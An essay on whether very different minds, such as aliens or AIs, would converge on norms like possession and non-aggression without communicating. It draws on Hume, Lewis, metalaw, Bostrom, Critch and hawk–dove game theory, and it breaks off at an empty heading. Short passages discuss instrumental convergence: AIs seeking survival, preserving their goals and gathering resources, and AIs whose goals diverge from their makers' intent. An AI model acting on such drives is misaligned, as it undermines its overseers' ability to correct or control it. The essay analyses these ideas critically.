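# Which norms very different intelligent agents might converge on without communication

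## What convergence without communication means and how to test a claim of it

Convergence without communication occurs when separate agents arrive at the same norm without exchanging messages, copying each other or learning from a common teacher. The idea comes up in moral philosophy, game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and speculation about alien civilisations and advanced AI. Some writers hold that minds with quite different origins and goals would still independently settle on a few of the same rules, such as leaving alone what another already holds, or not attacking first. Whether they would depends on what sort of thing a norm is and how much the agents can learn about each other.

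Suppose two groups with different origins reach the same spring in dry country. They share no language or gestures, and either could try to drive the other off. Each has to act before it knows what the other will do. It might expect the other to attack, to divide the water, or to follow a rule that the later arrival gives way. Each may have had good reasons for one of these expectations at home, but it is hard to say whether any of those reasons still hold at the spring.

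### Norms and conventions

A norm is a standard of behaviour that agents follow partly because they expect others to follow it, so shared behaviour alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do regardless of what they expect their neighbours to do. By contrast, nobody would ask for a salary that matches their education if they expected pay to follow seniority. The entry also sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform to a social norm on the condition that they believe both that others will conform and that others think one ought to.

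A norm can also exist when observers can't see anyone following it. The entry cites a 1972 study of the Ik, a people whose starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share a kill. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would conclude that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, when in fact the hunters were avoiding one. An observer can also see a norm where there is none. If one party at the spring is so strong that the other always flees, their behaviour is regular, but it is not a norm because it rests only on one side's power.

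In *Of the origin of justice and property*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume explained how such expectations could arise without an explicit agreement. He gave the example of two men rowing a boat, who pull together by a convention, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". Hume thought that property began in the same way. It is in my interest to leave you in possession of your goods if you do the same for me, and you see that you have a similar interest. This involves no promise, and could not at this stage, because Hume thought promising was also a convention.

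However, Hume's account requires contact. The two people must make their sense of a common interest known to each other, and the rule gains force slowly, through "repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it". Rowers, for example, feel the boat swerve when they fall out of time. Agents who have never interacted have no such experience to learn from.

The philosopher David Lewis rebuilt Hume's account using game theory in *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right is the usual example. Lewis's fuller definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, adds that all this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it,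 knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that some other regularity could have served the same purpose.

That last clause is a problem for claims of convergence. According to the encyclopedia, most theories that trace something to convention hold that neither the nature of things, nor general rational considerations, nor universal features of human bodies and minds determine which alternative people choose. If a norm is conventional in this full sense, two groups that have never been in touch will share it only by luck. So anyone who predicts that separate minds would share a norm is claiming either that the norm is less arbitrary than the choice of which side of the road to drive on, or that one of the arbitrary options would stand out to all of them. Some philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and Cailin O'Connor has proposed a measure based on how likely each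 outcome was to emerge. A graded view seems right here, since a norm might be likely to emerge among unlike agents without being inevitable.

### The games

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. As Lewis explains it, no one regrets their choice after learning how the others chose. A coordination game has several equilibria, and the agents do well only if their choices fit together. In the encyclopedia's example, two people want to dine together and choose between two restaurants. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the person choosing the row.

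| | Other goes to Luigi's | Other goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Go to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, and the numbers don't favour either. Small changes to the numbers give other games that matter later. If both diners would enjoy Fabio's more, the game is a Hi-Lo game. If each prefers a different restaurant but would still rather meet than not, it is a Battle of the Sexes. In the stag hunt, which Lewis took from Rousseau, hunters eat well if they all stay to catch a stag and badly if each goes off after a rabbit. Everyone chasing rabbits is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who stayed for the stag alone would get nothing. Separate agents could therefore converge on an arrangement even though all of them would prefer another, and mutual suspicion at the spring might be an example.

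Coordination sometimes requires agents to make different choices. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of dancing partners, where one steps forward as the other steps back. A spring with room for only one drinker at a time poses the same problem. Reason alone may not solve it. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that players who can describe themselves only as "me" and "other" have no way to coordinate on different choices without communicating. Any reason for one of them to drink first is equally a reason for the other to do so. They need some difference that both can see. The order of arrival is an obvious candidate, which is why possession rules attract so much attention.

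A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each agent does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the usual story the police question two suspects separately. Lewis's version has these payoffs:

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | −8, −8 | −1, −10 |
| **Stay silent** | −10, −1 | −2, −2 |

If the other player confesses, a player loses 8 by confessing and 10 by staying silent. If the other stays silent, the player loses 1 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so mutual confession is the only equilibrium. Both then lose 8, though each would lose only 2 if both stayed silent.

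Much of the disagreement over whether norms enforce themselves is about which of these games people are in. Course notes from Pomona College (2024) contrast Hume with the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes on this point. For Hobbes, leaving other people's possessions alone is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to do so does not help, because deciding whether to keep it is another prisoner's dilemma, and only a state can change the incentives. Hume thought the same conduct was more like rowing. The two views differ over the payoffs. If I would rather take your goods even when you leave mine alone, Hume's condition "provided that you do the same" gives me no reason to leave yours alone.

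In one of his sample coordination problems, the division of grazing land, Lewis assumes that nobody ever thinks it in his interest to take someone else's portion, because the struggle, the bad example and the general loss of confidence always seem to outweigh the gain. That is believable among neighbours who will meet again next week. Lewis did not settle whether it also holds for strangers at a spring, who may never meet again, and someone would have to argue that it does.

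Even in a coordination game where the agents' interests align, they still have to find the same equilibrium. A focal point is the option that agents choose because each expects it to stand out to the others. For example, two people who have lost each other in a town might both go to its only bridge. An option often stands out because of its label, which is a name, position or picture that does not affect the payoffs. Lewis drew here on the economist Thomas Schelling, whose informal experiments found that people often coordinate this way far better than chance. Lewis noted that an option can stand out even if it is uniquely bad. But if different options stand out in different ways, each agent must weigh those ways much as the others do. Human subjects often do, but it would be rash to assume that a mind with other senses would.

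Nor is it always enough to have a fair idea of what the other will do. In one of Lewis's examples both agents get 3 if they both pick the first option and 1 if they both pick the second. An agent who picks the first while the other picks the second brings a loss of 26 on both, and the opposite mismatch pays nothing. If p is the probability that the other picks the first option, picking it oneself is better only when

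3p − 26(1 − p) > 1 − p,

which means that p must be greater than 0.9. An agent who is 80 per cent sure should play safe, even though the better outcome is in plain view. Putting down one's weapons in front of strangers probably has payoffs of this shape.

### Meeting, knowing of, and inferring

Claims about convergence often slide between cases that differ in what the agents can find out.

Parties that meet but cannot talk, like those at the spring, can still see what the other does. They can retaliate when attacked, or notice that yesterday's truce held and repeat it, and Hume's slow process can begin. Strictly speaking, only the norms they already share when they first meet count as convergence without communication. After that, their actions start to work as messages, so a rule that develops over a month of sharing the spring is partly a product of communication.

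Other parties know of each other but never meet. Each might have found the other's ruins, or seen its light from too far away for a reply to arrive in time. They cannot reward or punish each other. They can only use the kind of reasoning Lewis called replication, in which I work out what you will do by putting myself in your place, including your attempt to put yourself in mine. Lewis compared people who reason this way to "windowless monads", the sealed-off minds of Leibniz's philosophy. They still need premises about what the other wants, what it believes and how rational it is. In Lewis's account, people get these premises from dealing with one another in the world, and parties with only ruins or distant light to go on would have rather few of them.

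In the case with the least information, the parties only infer each other's existence. Each reasons that the universe is large and that somebody like itself is probably out there. It has no evidence about any particular stranger, so it must base its expectations entirely on what agents in general are like. Writers call coordination "acausal" when the agents cannot affect each other and only reason about each other. The term covers both this case and the previous one.

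An argument that works in one of these cases may fail in another. Fear of retaliation gives an agent reason to leave a neighbour's goats alone, but not to respect the claims of a civilisation that will never learn what the agent did.

### Where agreement comes from

Two groups can come to share a norm in three ways, and only the first two count as convergence. They may have faced the same problem that has only one good solution. They may have reasoned the same way and reached the same answer, even where several were possible. Or they may both have inherited the norm.

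Facing the same problem is a more demanding condition than it sounds. Hume traced property to circumstances in which people are selfish or only narrowly generous, goods are scarce, and goods change hands easily. Peace of mind cannot be stolen, and an attacker who destroys someone's bodily advantages does not acquire them. Only possessions can be seized and be just as useful to the person who takes them. Without scarcity, the property rule disappears too, as Hume observed of air and water. Elsewhere he asked why anyone would call an object his own if he could reach out and take another just as valuable. Two parties at a spring that could supply a city need no possession rule, whatever their origins, and an agent whose wealth consisted of skills that nobody could take from it might never think of one.

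Hume believed that, in the right circumstances, the rule of stable possession was so simple and obvious that people could not go long without it, partly because every parent must establish it to keep the peace among the children. This explanation is plausible for humans, but it relies on families, so a mind that never had a childhood would need to arrive at the rule some other way.

Agents who reason the same way can agree even when the problem itself doesn't favor one answer. Two strangers trying to meet may both go to the bridge because each expects the other to choose the place that stands out, although any meeting place would have worked. This kind of agreement depends on similar minds, so it becomes less likely the more the agents differ.

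Inheritance can look exactly like either of these from outside. In another of Lewis's examples, I tell you a story about people who lost each other in the subway and happened to meet again at Charles Street. The next day you and I get separated in the same way, and we both go to Charles Street without communicating. An onlooker might think we each came up with the idea independently, but we both got it from the story, which would have had the same effect if it were false. Agreement through a shared ancestor, whether biological or cultural, is called common descent. It makes the number of societies that share a rule an unreliable measure of convergence, because a hundred societies that took the rule from one source are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

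### How closely the norms must match

Two agents at a spring could both accept the norm "respect property" and still fight over the water. If one believes the water belongs to whoever reaches it first, and the other believes it belongs to whoever has tended the spring for years, each can follow its own rule scrupulously and consider the other a thief.

A general rule can leave its details unsettled. In *Treatise III*, Hume explained why possession should be stable, but he needed a separate section for the rules that settle who owns what. Lewis remarked that "No convention determines every detail of behavior". In the grazing example, any division that people keep to is a convention, and a better one might also cover what happens when a herder dies, perhaps by giving the vacant portion to the oldest boy without land. An outsider could not infer that inheritance rule just from the idea of keeping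 off other people's land. Humans can find even other humans' conventions hard to identify. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* mentions that a driver newly arrived in a foreign country may struggle to tell which convention the locals follow, or whether they follow any.

The opposite mistake is to describe two practices so loosely that they are bound to match. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back. One can say that the two people did different things, since one dialled and the other waited, or that they did the same thing, since both followed the rule. Lewis pointed out that any combination of actions falls under some common description. So it proves little that two societies both "respect property" if that description is broad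 enough to fit almost any conduct. The useful level of detail is the one that would let a newcomer know what to do at the spring.

### The checks

Once a claim has fixed the norm at that level of detail, and has said whether the agents meet, know of each other or only infer each other, these questions apply to it:

1. **Would the norm enforce itself?** Among agents that do meet, each would have to do better by keeping the rule when the others keep it, with no third party standing by to punish. This is the dispute between Hobbes and Hume over payoffs.
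2. **Would agents that never meet have reason to follow it?** Retaliation and reputation drop out here, so a yes to the first question does not carry over. Neither does a no, if some other kind of reason takes their place.
3. **Would they pick this norm out of several that work?** A rule can be a perfectly good equilibrium and have a dozen rivals that are just as good.
4. **Do people in fact manage to coordinate without talking?** If they do, it matters how much of their success comes from a shared background that other minds would lack.
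5. **Do human societies agree on the norm?** The count has to allow for common descent.
6. **Have human groups kept to it with strangers they could not talk to?** A rule that people observe among themselves may stop at the edge of the group.
7. **Do AI models settle on the same choices when they cannot exchange messages?** If they do, they may have got those choices from the same human writing.

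## Who claims that very different minds would share norms, and why

In September 1956, before anyone had put a satellite into orbit, Andrew Haley presented a paper to the International Astronautical Congress in Rome on "metalaw", his term for rules for dealings with alien minds. Haley was a lawyer who represented the American Rocket Society. Later writers have argued on quite different grounds that minds with little in common would share certain rules, though they don't agree on which rules.

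### Law between humans and extraterrestrials

Haley complained that all law so far had been "starkly anthropocentric", according to *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a history of the episode. He thought the Golden Rule would fail between species, because treating other beings as we want to be treated might destroy them. He proposed instead that we treat others as they desire to be treated. He added that a ship should land on another world only if the contact would injure neither side and the inhabitants had invited it. Haley thought it would be better to destroy mankind than to let anyone violate these conditions.

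Haley was telling humans how to behave, not predicting that others would work out the same rule, so this is not quite a claim of convergence. He expected "an indefinite number of natures", each with its own framework of natural law. He came nearest to a prediction in a 1955 talk that drew on sixteenth-century Spanish jurists who had defended the peoples of the Americas against the conquistadors. They believed in a natural law that human reason could discover, and if they were right, other reasoners might discover it too. Haley was also concerned with politics on Earth. *Making Outer Space Legal* argues that his universal law supported the American wish to fly satellites over other countries, because it limited national sovereignty.

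His rule would be little help at the spring, where neither group knows what the other wants. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, pointed out that we would have to interact with another species to learn its wishes, and that doing so might already cause harm. Even knowing those wishes would not settle every case. The lawyer Michael Bohlander argued in *Metalaw* (2021) that if A must do as B wishes and B must do as A wishes, neither may insist on its own wishes, and the two commands cancel out unless the wishes happen to coincide. He adapted an example in which humans are allied with a species that enslaves and eats the enemies it defeats. The rule might require the humans to join in, but it might equally require the allies to excuse them, and no court exists to decide which should happen.

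The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan made a more ambitious attempt in *Relations with Alien Intelligences* (1970), which sought rules that would hold for every intelligent species. He began by listing the conditions that any parties to such a law must meet. According to Freitas's *Xenology* (1979), each party must be alive, in the sense that it builds order against the general drift towards disorder, or entropy. Each must also have intelligence, consciousness, free will, empathy and at least some will to live. They must be able to detect each other physically, and both must exist or act in three-dimensional space. Fasan then applied Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on any principle that one could not want everyone to follow, and derived eleven ranked rules.

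| Rank | Rule | Fasan's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No race may demand the impossible | Living things cannot do it |
| 2 | No race has to obey a rule if obeying would be practical suicide | Life tends to preserve itself |
| 3 | All intelligent races have equal rights | The will to live stops a race from ranking itself lower, and if one could rank itself higher, all could |
| 4 | Each race determines its own affairs | Nobody is sovereign over an equal |
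| 5 | Avoid harming another race | Harm increases disorder for intelligent life |
| 6 | Each race has a right to its living space | Whatever exists in three dimensions needs room |
| 7 | Each race may defend itself | Otherwise a race that obeyed the rule against harm would be helpless before one that did not |
| 8 | Preserving one race comes before developing another | A race must exist before it can develop |
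| 9 | Whoever does damage must repair it | Otherwise the injured race may retaliate by force |
| 10 | Races must keep their agreements | A race that relies on a broken promise suffers harm |
| 11 | Helping another race is an ethical principle, not a legal duty | No race may demand that another damage itself in order to help |

Fasan's list includes versions of both non-aggression and possession, but the exemption for survival outranks the ban on harm, so a group dying of thirst would apparently be free to drive the other away from the spring. If both groups are dying, it is unclear what they should do under the list. The right to living space also leaves open which space belongs to whom. Fasan's partners are not very alien either, since a being with free will, empathy and a wish to live is already a good part of the way to human morality. The law does not cover beings without empathy.

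Freitas objected to the use of Kant for a related reason. Kant divided creatures into the rational and the rest, and did not consider minds that might be as far above ours as we are above a beehive. Freitas therefore dropped the categorical imperative and kept only the part about entropy, that living beings should act so as to reduce the total disorder of the universe. From this he derived duties to avoid destroying, to preserve and to create, in that order. He also derived the rules that a being has greater rights the more order it creates, and that a race should submit to the acts of a more ordered race if the information gained exceeds the disorder suffered. Fasan had ruled out compulsory suicide for any race, but Freitas's rules permit a race to commit suicide if this would add enough order to the universe.

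So two human writers both started from entropy, but one arrived at equality and the other at a hierarchy. Other proposals that Freitas collected disagree about property. Three legal scholars held in 1963 that we may use another race's resources if that race does not use them. In 1974 the writer Sylvia Engdahl held the opposite, that colonists must leave alone every world in another species' solar system because that species will someday need them. I would not expect alien jurists to disagree less than these human writers do.

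Bohlander is sceptical of metalaw. He argues that even if extraterrestrials are advanced and therefore rational, they would not necessarily act ethically, and he cites the Nazis, who used advanced science rationally to carry out an immoral policy. Humans are also the only civilisation anyone has been able to study, so every proposed metalaw generalises from a single case.

### Ideas that any problem-solver might reach

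Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could converse with aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He reasoned that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage them, it needs some notion of a thing, a cause and a goal, and some way to allocate what is scarce. Minsky called this the economics argument.

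His other argument, which he called sparseness, was that every search for ideas will find the same few, because they are much simpler than anything else that could do the same work. With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky went through the simplest Turing machines (sets of rules for an idealised computer) to see what they did. Of the first few thousand, some just stopped, many erased their input and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in the sense that they repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. A machine that did something similar but not identical would have to be far more complicated, so a growing mind would be unlikely to find it first.

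Arithmetic also resists small changes. If you try to do without the number 4 and decide that 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. By the time all the sums work again, you have only given the old numbers new names.

Minsky guessed that utility was another of these isolated ideas, and that we could use it to discuss trade with aliens. But agents can share a concept without sharing a norm. Both groups at the spring might understand what a trade is, and how much the water is worth to the other side, and still fight. Sparseness would favour a particular norm only if no equally simple rule did the same job, and driving on the left is as simple as driving on the right and works just as well. Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He thought they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, and that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things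 can vary in so many ways.

### Whether different goals lead to the same means

Minds that share concepts may still want different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow 2024) gives the examples of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. If the thesis is correct, we cannot infer from a mind's intelligence alone that it will care about anyone's property.

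Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence holds that agents with quite different goals might all try to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and gather resources, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal. If so, they would at least share the problem from which Hume derived property, which is that goods are scarce and others can seize them. They would not necessarily share his solution, because two groups that want the same water have a reason to fight as well as to look for a rule.

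Gallow asks how much convergence remains if we know nothing about an agent's desires. He represents those desires as a function D, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that satisfy the agent better. He draws D at random, gives the agent a decision and works out which option has the highest expected utility, meaning the average of D weighted by the probability of each outcome. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. No option therefore suits every possible agent, but some might still have the highest expected utility more often than chance.

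Gallow found three such biases. Agents lean towards options that leave less to chance, that preserve their present desires, and that give them more choices later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. One reason is that something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but Gallow does not try to become a billionaire, because the time it would take matters more.

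The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects at an earlier step, arguing in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that the thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to come about, and on another, by fitting it well. Sharadin concludes that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes even the preservation of goals, arguing that an agent which abandons a goal no longer has it, and so has not neglected the means to any goal it has.

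These objections probably matter less for extraterrestrials than for minds in general. Gallow draws desires at random, but evolved desires aren't random, since creatures indifferent to their own survival tend to leave few descendants. An evolved party at the spring very likely wants to live, but we would have to find out whether a designed one does.

### Norms among civilisations that never meet

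In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch applies the idea of shared norms to civilisations that have no contact. He begins with a familiar story about acausal trade, in which one civilisation cares about animal welfare and another cares about beautiful paperclips. Each simulates the other and finds that it would return a favour, so the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives.

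Critch agrees that such civilisations could have something to offer each other, but he thinks norms matter more than one-to-one trades. He argues that it would be more efficient to work out what civilisations in general value, and produce that, than to bargain with partners one at a time. Civilisations could also settle on rules against harming outsiders, and could support those rules by refusing certain trades. In his account they would do this by reasoning about one another's reasoning, which takes less computation than simulating one another.

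The norms Critch considers most likely to be shared concern boundaries, which he defines as anything that roughly separates causes on one side from causes on the other. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall, a division between social groups and a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "You should get my consent before entering my home" is a norm of this kind, unlike a norm of copying each season's fashions. On the largest scale, he holds that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and that civilisations that cannot physically reach us should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas. He left the full argument that boundaries would stand out to any mind for later.

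The rule about visiting Earth is close to Haley's rule that a ship must wait for an invitation. But Haley and Critch both belong to a species with skins, houses and borders, so their agreement may owe more to common descent than to convergence. Of the two norms at the spring, consent fairly directly supports the one against attacking a person. It protects possessions only once they are inside somebody's boundary, so it does not yet protect the unfenced water.

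Critch does not think such norms compel anyone. Humans often treat each other badly despite them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found its emphasis on boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and saw little mathematical support for it. Critch treated moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt to work out such norms, but the reviewer thought it probably contains biases peculiar to humans and to Earth. The reviewer suggested that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals, for some reason we have not thought of, and have a norm against them. The reviewer also asked who would count as a party to the norms. A powerful agent needs others' goodwill less. Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as rule-breakers whom others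 may exploit.

The computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether civilisations would need norms at all. Each might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging is risky, and that civilisations would first have to settle whether, how and how far to do it. The result depends on the method. Suppose two parties must divide ten units of a resource, and each values its share at one point per unit. If one party rewrites itself to value each unit at a thousand points, choosing the division with the highest total score gives that party everything. Choosing the division with the highest product of the two scores still gives an equal split. Critch regards the choice between such methods as a matter of setting boundaries, and therefore considers boundaries more fundamental than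 utility.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that merging could work without rules, but it supports a rather abstract boundary. Civilisations could agree on a formula for combining their goals and, once they had combined them, not need a rule about entering one another's homes.

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch returned to the subject and argued that very different civilisations would tend to agree on some moral questions. He imagines putting a question, such as whether lying is good or bad, separately to every member of a vast and varied population of civilisations. They share no history except that all come from successful civilisations, and it is common knowledge that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch expects agreement on some questions because the pressures of survival and growth favour some norms over their opposites.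 He distinguishes this from the claim that the most common answer is morally right. Agreement on an answer also doesn't establish how civilisations would behave, since one could give the expected answer and still rob its neighbours. A commenter on the essay objected that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Civilisations might call "stealing" in general bad, but if asked separately about insiders and outsiders, they might agree that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. The answer about outsiders is the relevant one for strangers meeting at a spring.

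### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes a "cosmic host", the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of everything that exists. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks that such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, and that it may have norms that we have moral and prudential reasons to respect.

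Bostrom describes several ways in which its members could come to share norms. They might separately develop the same preferences. Some people have held that sufficiently enlightened minds always do, and advanced societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves might gradually adopt the same values. AIs whose goals differ from what their makers intended might even tend to differ in the same direction. Bostrom grants that the possible goals of such AIs are unlimited, and offers this last idea only because nobody understands the mechanisms well. Members with different preferences might instead coordinate by modelling one another's choices, or through contact, as human societies do, though norms that grew out of contact would not be convergence without communication.

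Bostrom does not assume that any of this succeeds. The members of the host might be fully united, independent of one another, or in conflict. He suggests that even enemies might want a common norm, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. If the host were a single all-powerful being, it would not need convergence, and its commands would rest on power alone. Bostrom also argues that human societies' not having converged so far is not strong evidence against later convergence, since great technological changes lie ahead. That may be true, but no one can check much of it now.

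He says much less about what the norms would require. A good cosmic citizen would "presumably" be cooperative, respect the preferences of the host and not push its own interests too hard. It might have permission to use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. This is the closest he comes to a rule of possession, and he doesn't specify how much it could use. He also doesn't decide how much say each civilisation should have. He lists several possibilities, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for civilisations that arrived earlier.

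A forum analysis from March 2026 breaks Bostrom's case into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Some form of rationality must be a useful guide to alien and artificial minds. Some civilisations must be able to coordinate at a great scale, and must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must bind us or give us prudent reasons to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

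The analysis, which also reports early tests of AI models on such questions, tries to supply the content that Bostrom left out. It proposes five minimal norms for reflective, cooperative agents that care about what happens across the universe:

- keep accurate beliefs that can change with the evidence, and avoid self-deception;
- give some moral weight to every being whose welfare matters;
- put the reduction of extreme suffering ahead of gains in mild pleasure;
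- seek compromises with other agents, in proportion to how strongly one's choices are linked with theirs;
- prefer reversible actions and avoid destroying value for good.

The list includes neither property nor non-aggression. Compromise comes closest, but two groups could compromise by sharing the spring, taking turns or paying for access, and only some of these would respect the first group's claim. The restriction to cooperative agents also assumes much of what a claim of convergence would have to show. According to the analysis, any rational agent in a large universe would have instrumental reasons to adopt all five norms. This is most plausible for accurate beliefs, which help with almost any goal. It is much harder to see why an agent that did not already care about suffering would put reducing it first.

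## Would the norm enforce itself? Possession and non-aggression as games

If the groups at the spring care only about their own ends, a norm will enforce itself only if neither group can gain by breaking it while the other keeps it. A norm can pass this test and still never get started, so it also helps to check what happens when only a few agents follow it.

Biologists have done much of this work, because animals fight over food, mates and territory with no authority to stop them.

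### Hawks and doves

Animals of the same species often settle disputes by roaring or pushing, without serious injury. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz thought they held back to avoid endangering the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price argued that restraint could benefit the individual animal, regardless of its effect on the species. People often credit their paper with the hawk–dove game, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the paper did not strictly use that model. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) presents a simple version of the game.

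Two animals want the same thing, which is worth V to either of them. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs it D. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each is as likely to win V as to lose D, so each averages (V − D)/2. A hawk takes everything from a dove. Two doves settle the matter harmlessly and each wins half the time. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the animal choosing the row gets:

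| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

The numbers stand for expected offspring, so whichever strategy earns more becomes commoner. Among doves, a rare hawk gets 4 where the others get 2, and hawks spread. Among hawks, who lose 3 per contest, a rare dove loses nothing, and doves spread. The population settles where both do equally well. If h is the proportion of hawks, that happens when

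−3h + 4(1 − h) = 2(1 − h),

which gives h = 0.4. In general the proportion is V/D. Everyone then earns 1.2 on average, although they would all earn 2 if nobody ever fought.

Maynard Smith and Parker call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population has adopted it, no rare mutant with a different strategy can do better. To put it exactly, write E(I, J) for what strategy I earns against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

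- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Under the second line, mutants that do as well as everyone else while rare must do worse once they begin to meet each other. Playing hawk 40 per cent of the time is stable for this reason. Against an animal using this mixed strategy, hawks and doves both earn 1.2, the same as another animal using it would. But the animal loses only 1.2 to a hawk, whereas two hawks lose 3 each, and it earns 2.8 from a dove, whereas two doves earn 2 each.

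None of this requires an animal to think, because "natural selection replaces reason" (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). A stable habit among butterflies is not yet a norm, because butterflies presumably have no expectations about what others ought to do. But agents that learn from experience or calculate their advantage face the same payoffs, so if a mutant can't gain by breaking a rule, neither can they.

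### Letting the holder keep it

Now suppose both animals can see which of them arrived first. Biologists call the possession rule the "bourgeois" strategy, which means playing hawk as the holder and dove as the newcomer. If every animal follows the rule and is the holder half the time, each gets 4 as holder and nothing as newcomer, for an average of 2, and nobody gets hurt. The table shows how a lone animal would do in a population that follows the rule.

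| Lone animal's strategy | As holder | As newcomer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Always dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse rule (holder gives way) | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

The hawk gains nothing from its aggression as a holder, since newcomers would have left it alone anyway, and it ends up in a damaging fight whenever it is the newcomer. The rule therefore needs no enforcement beyond the holder's readiness to fight. The rule can also get started with only a few followers in the old mixed population. They average the usual 1.2 against strangers but 2 with each other, while strangers average only 0.8 against them.

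Both animals have to agree on who the holder is. Maynard Smith and Parker found that serious fights return when the contestants have imperfect information about their roles. At the spring, if those who arrived first and those who have tended it for years both think they are the holders, both will fight, and each can expect to lose 3.

A more serious limitation is that the simple game gives two groups a reason to have some rule about who gives way, but does not favour possession. Swapping "holder" and "newcomer" throughout the table leaves every number the same. A population in which the holder always gives way also averages 2, and a lone follower of the possession rule would average −0.5 in it. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contests with a visible difference of this kind typically have two stable solutions, one favouring each role. The difference does not have to be the order of arrival.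 Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, suggest that the animal facing the sun might as well be the one to give way.

The possession rule also fails when the prize, V, exceeds the loss from injury, D. If the prize rises from 4 to 12 and the loss stays at 10, two hawks average 1 each, so a fight is worth having. Followers of the rule average 6 among themselves. A lone hawk among them gets 12 as the holder and 1 as the newcomer, for an average of 6.5, so hawks spread until everyone fights and averages 1. Anyone who then went back to the rule would average 0.5. In general, a lone hawk averages (V − D)/4 more than the followers.

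With the larger prize, playing hawk is better whatever the other player does, because it brings 1 instead of 0 against a hawk and 12 instead of 6 against a dove. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute between Hobbes and Hume therefore depends partly on whether the harm from losing a fight is greater than the value of the goods. If it is, Hume's account of possession can work without a state, but if the harm is smaller, Hobbes has the stronger argument.

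Some animals do face Hobbes's version of the game. Leimar and McNamara report that newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony, and a queen that gives way will have no later chance. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge in a fig. A group that will die of thirst if it leaves the spring is in much the same position as a honeybee queen.

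### What breaks the tie

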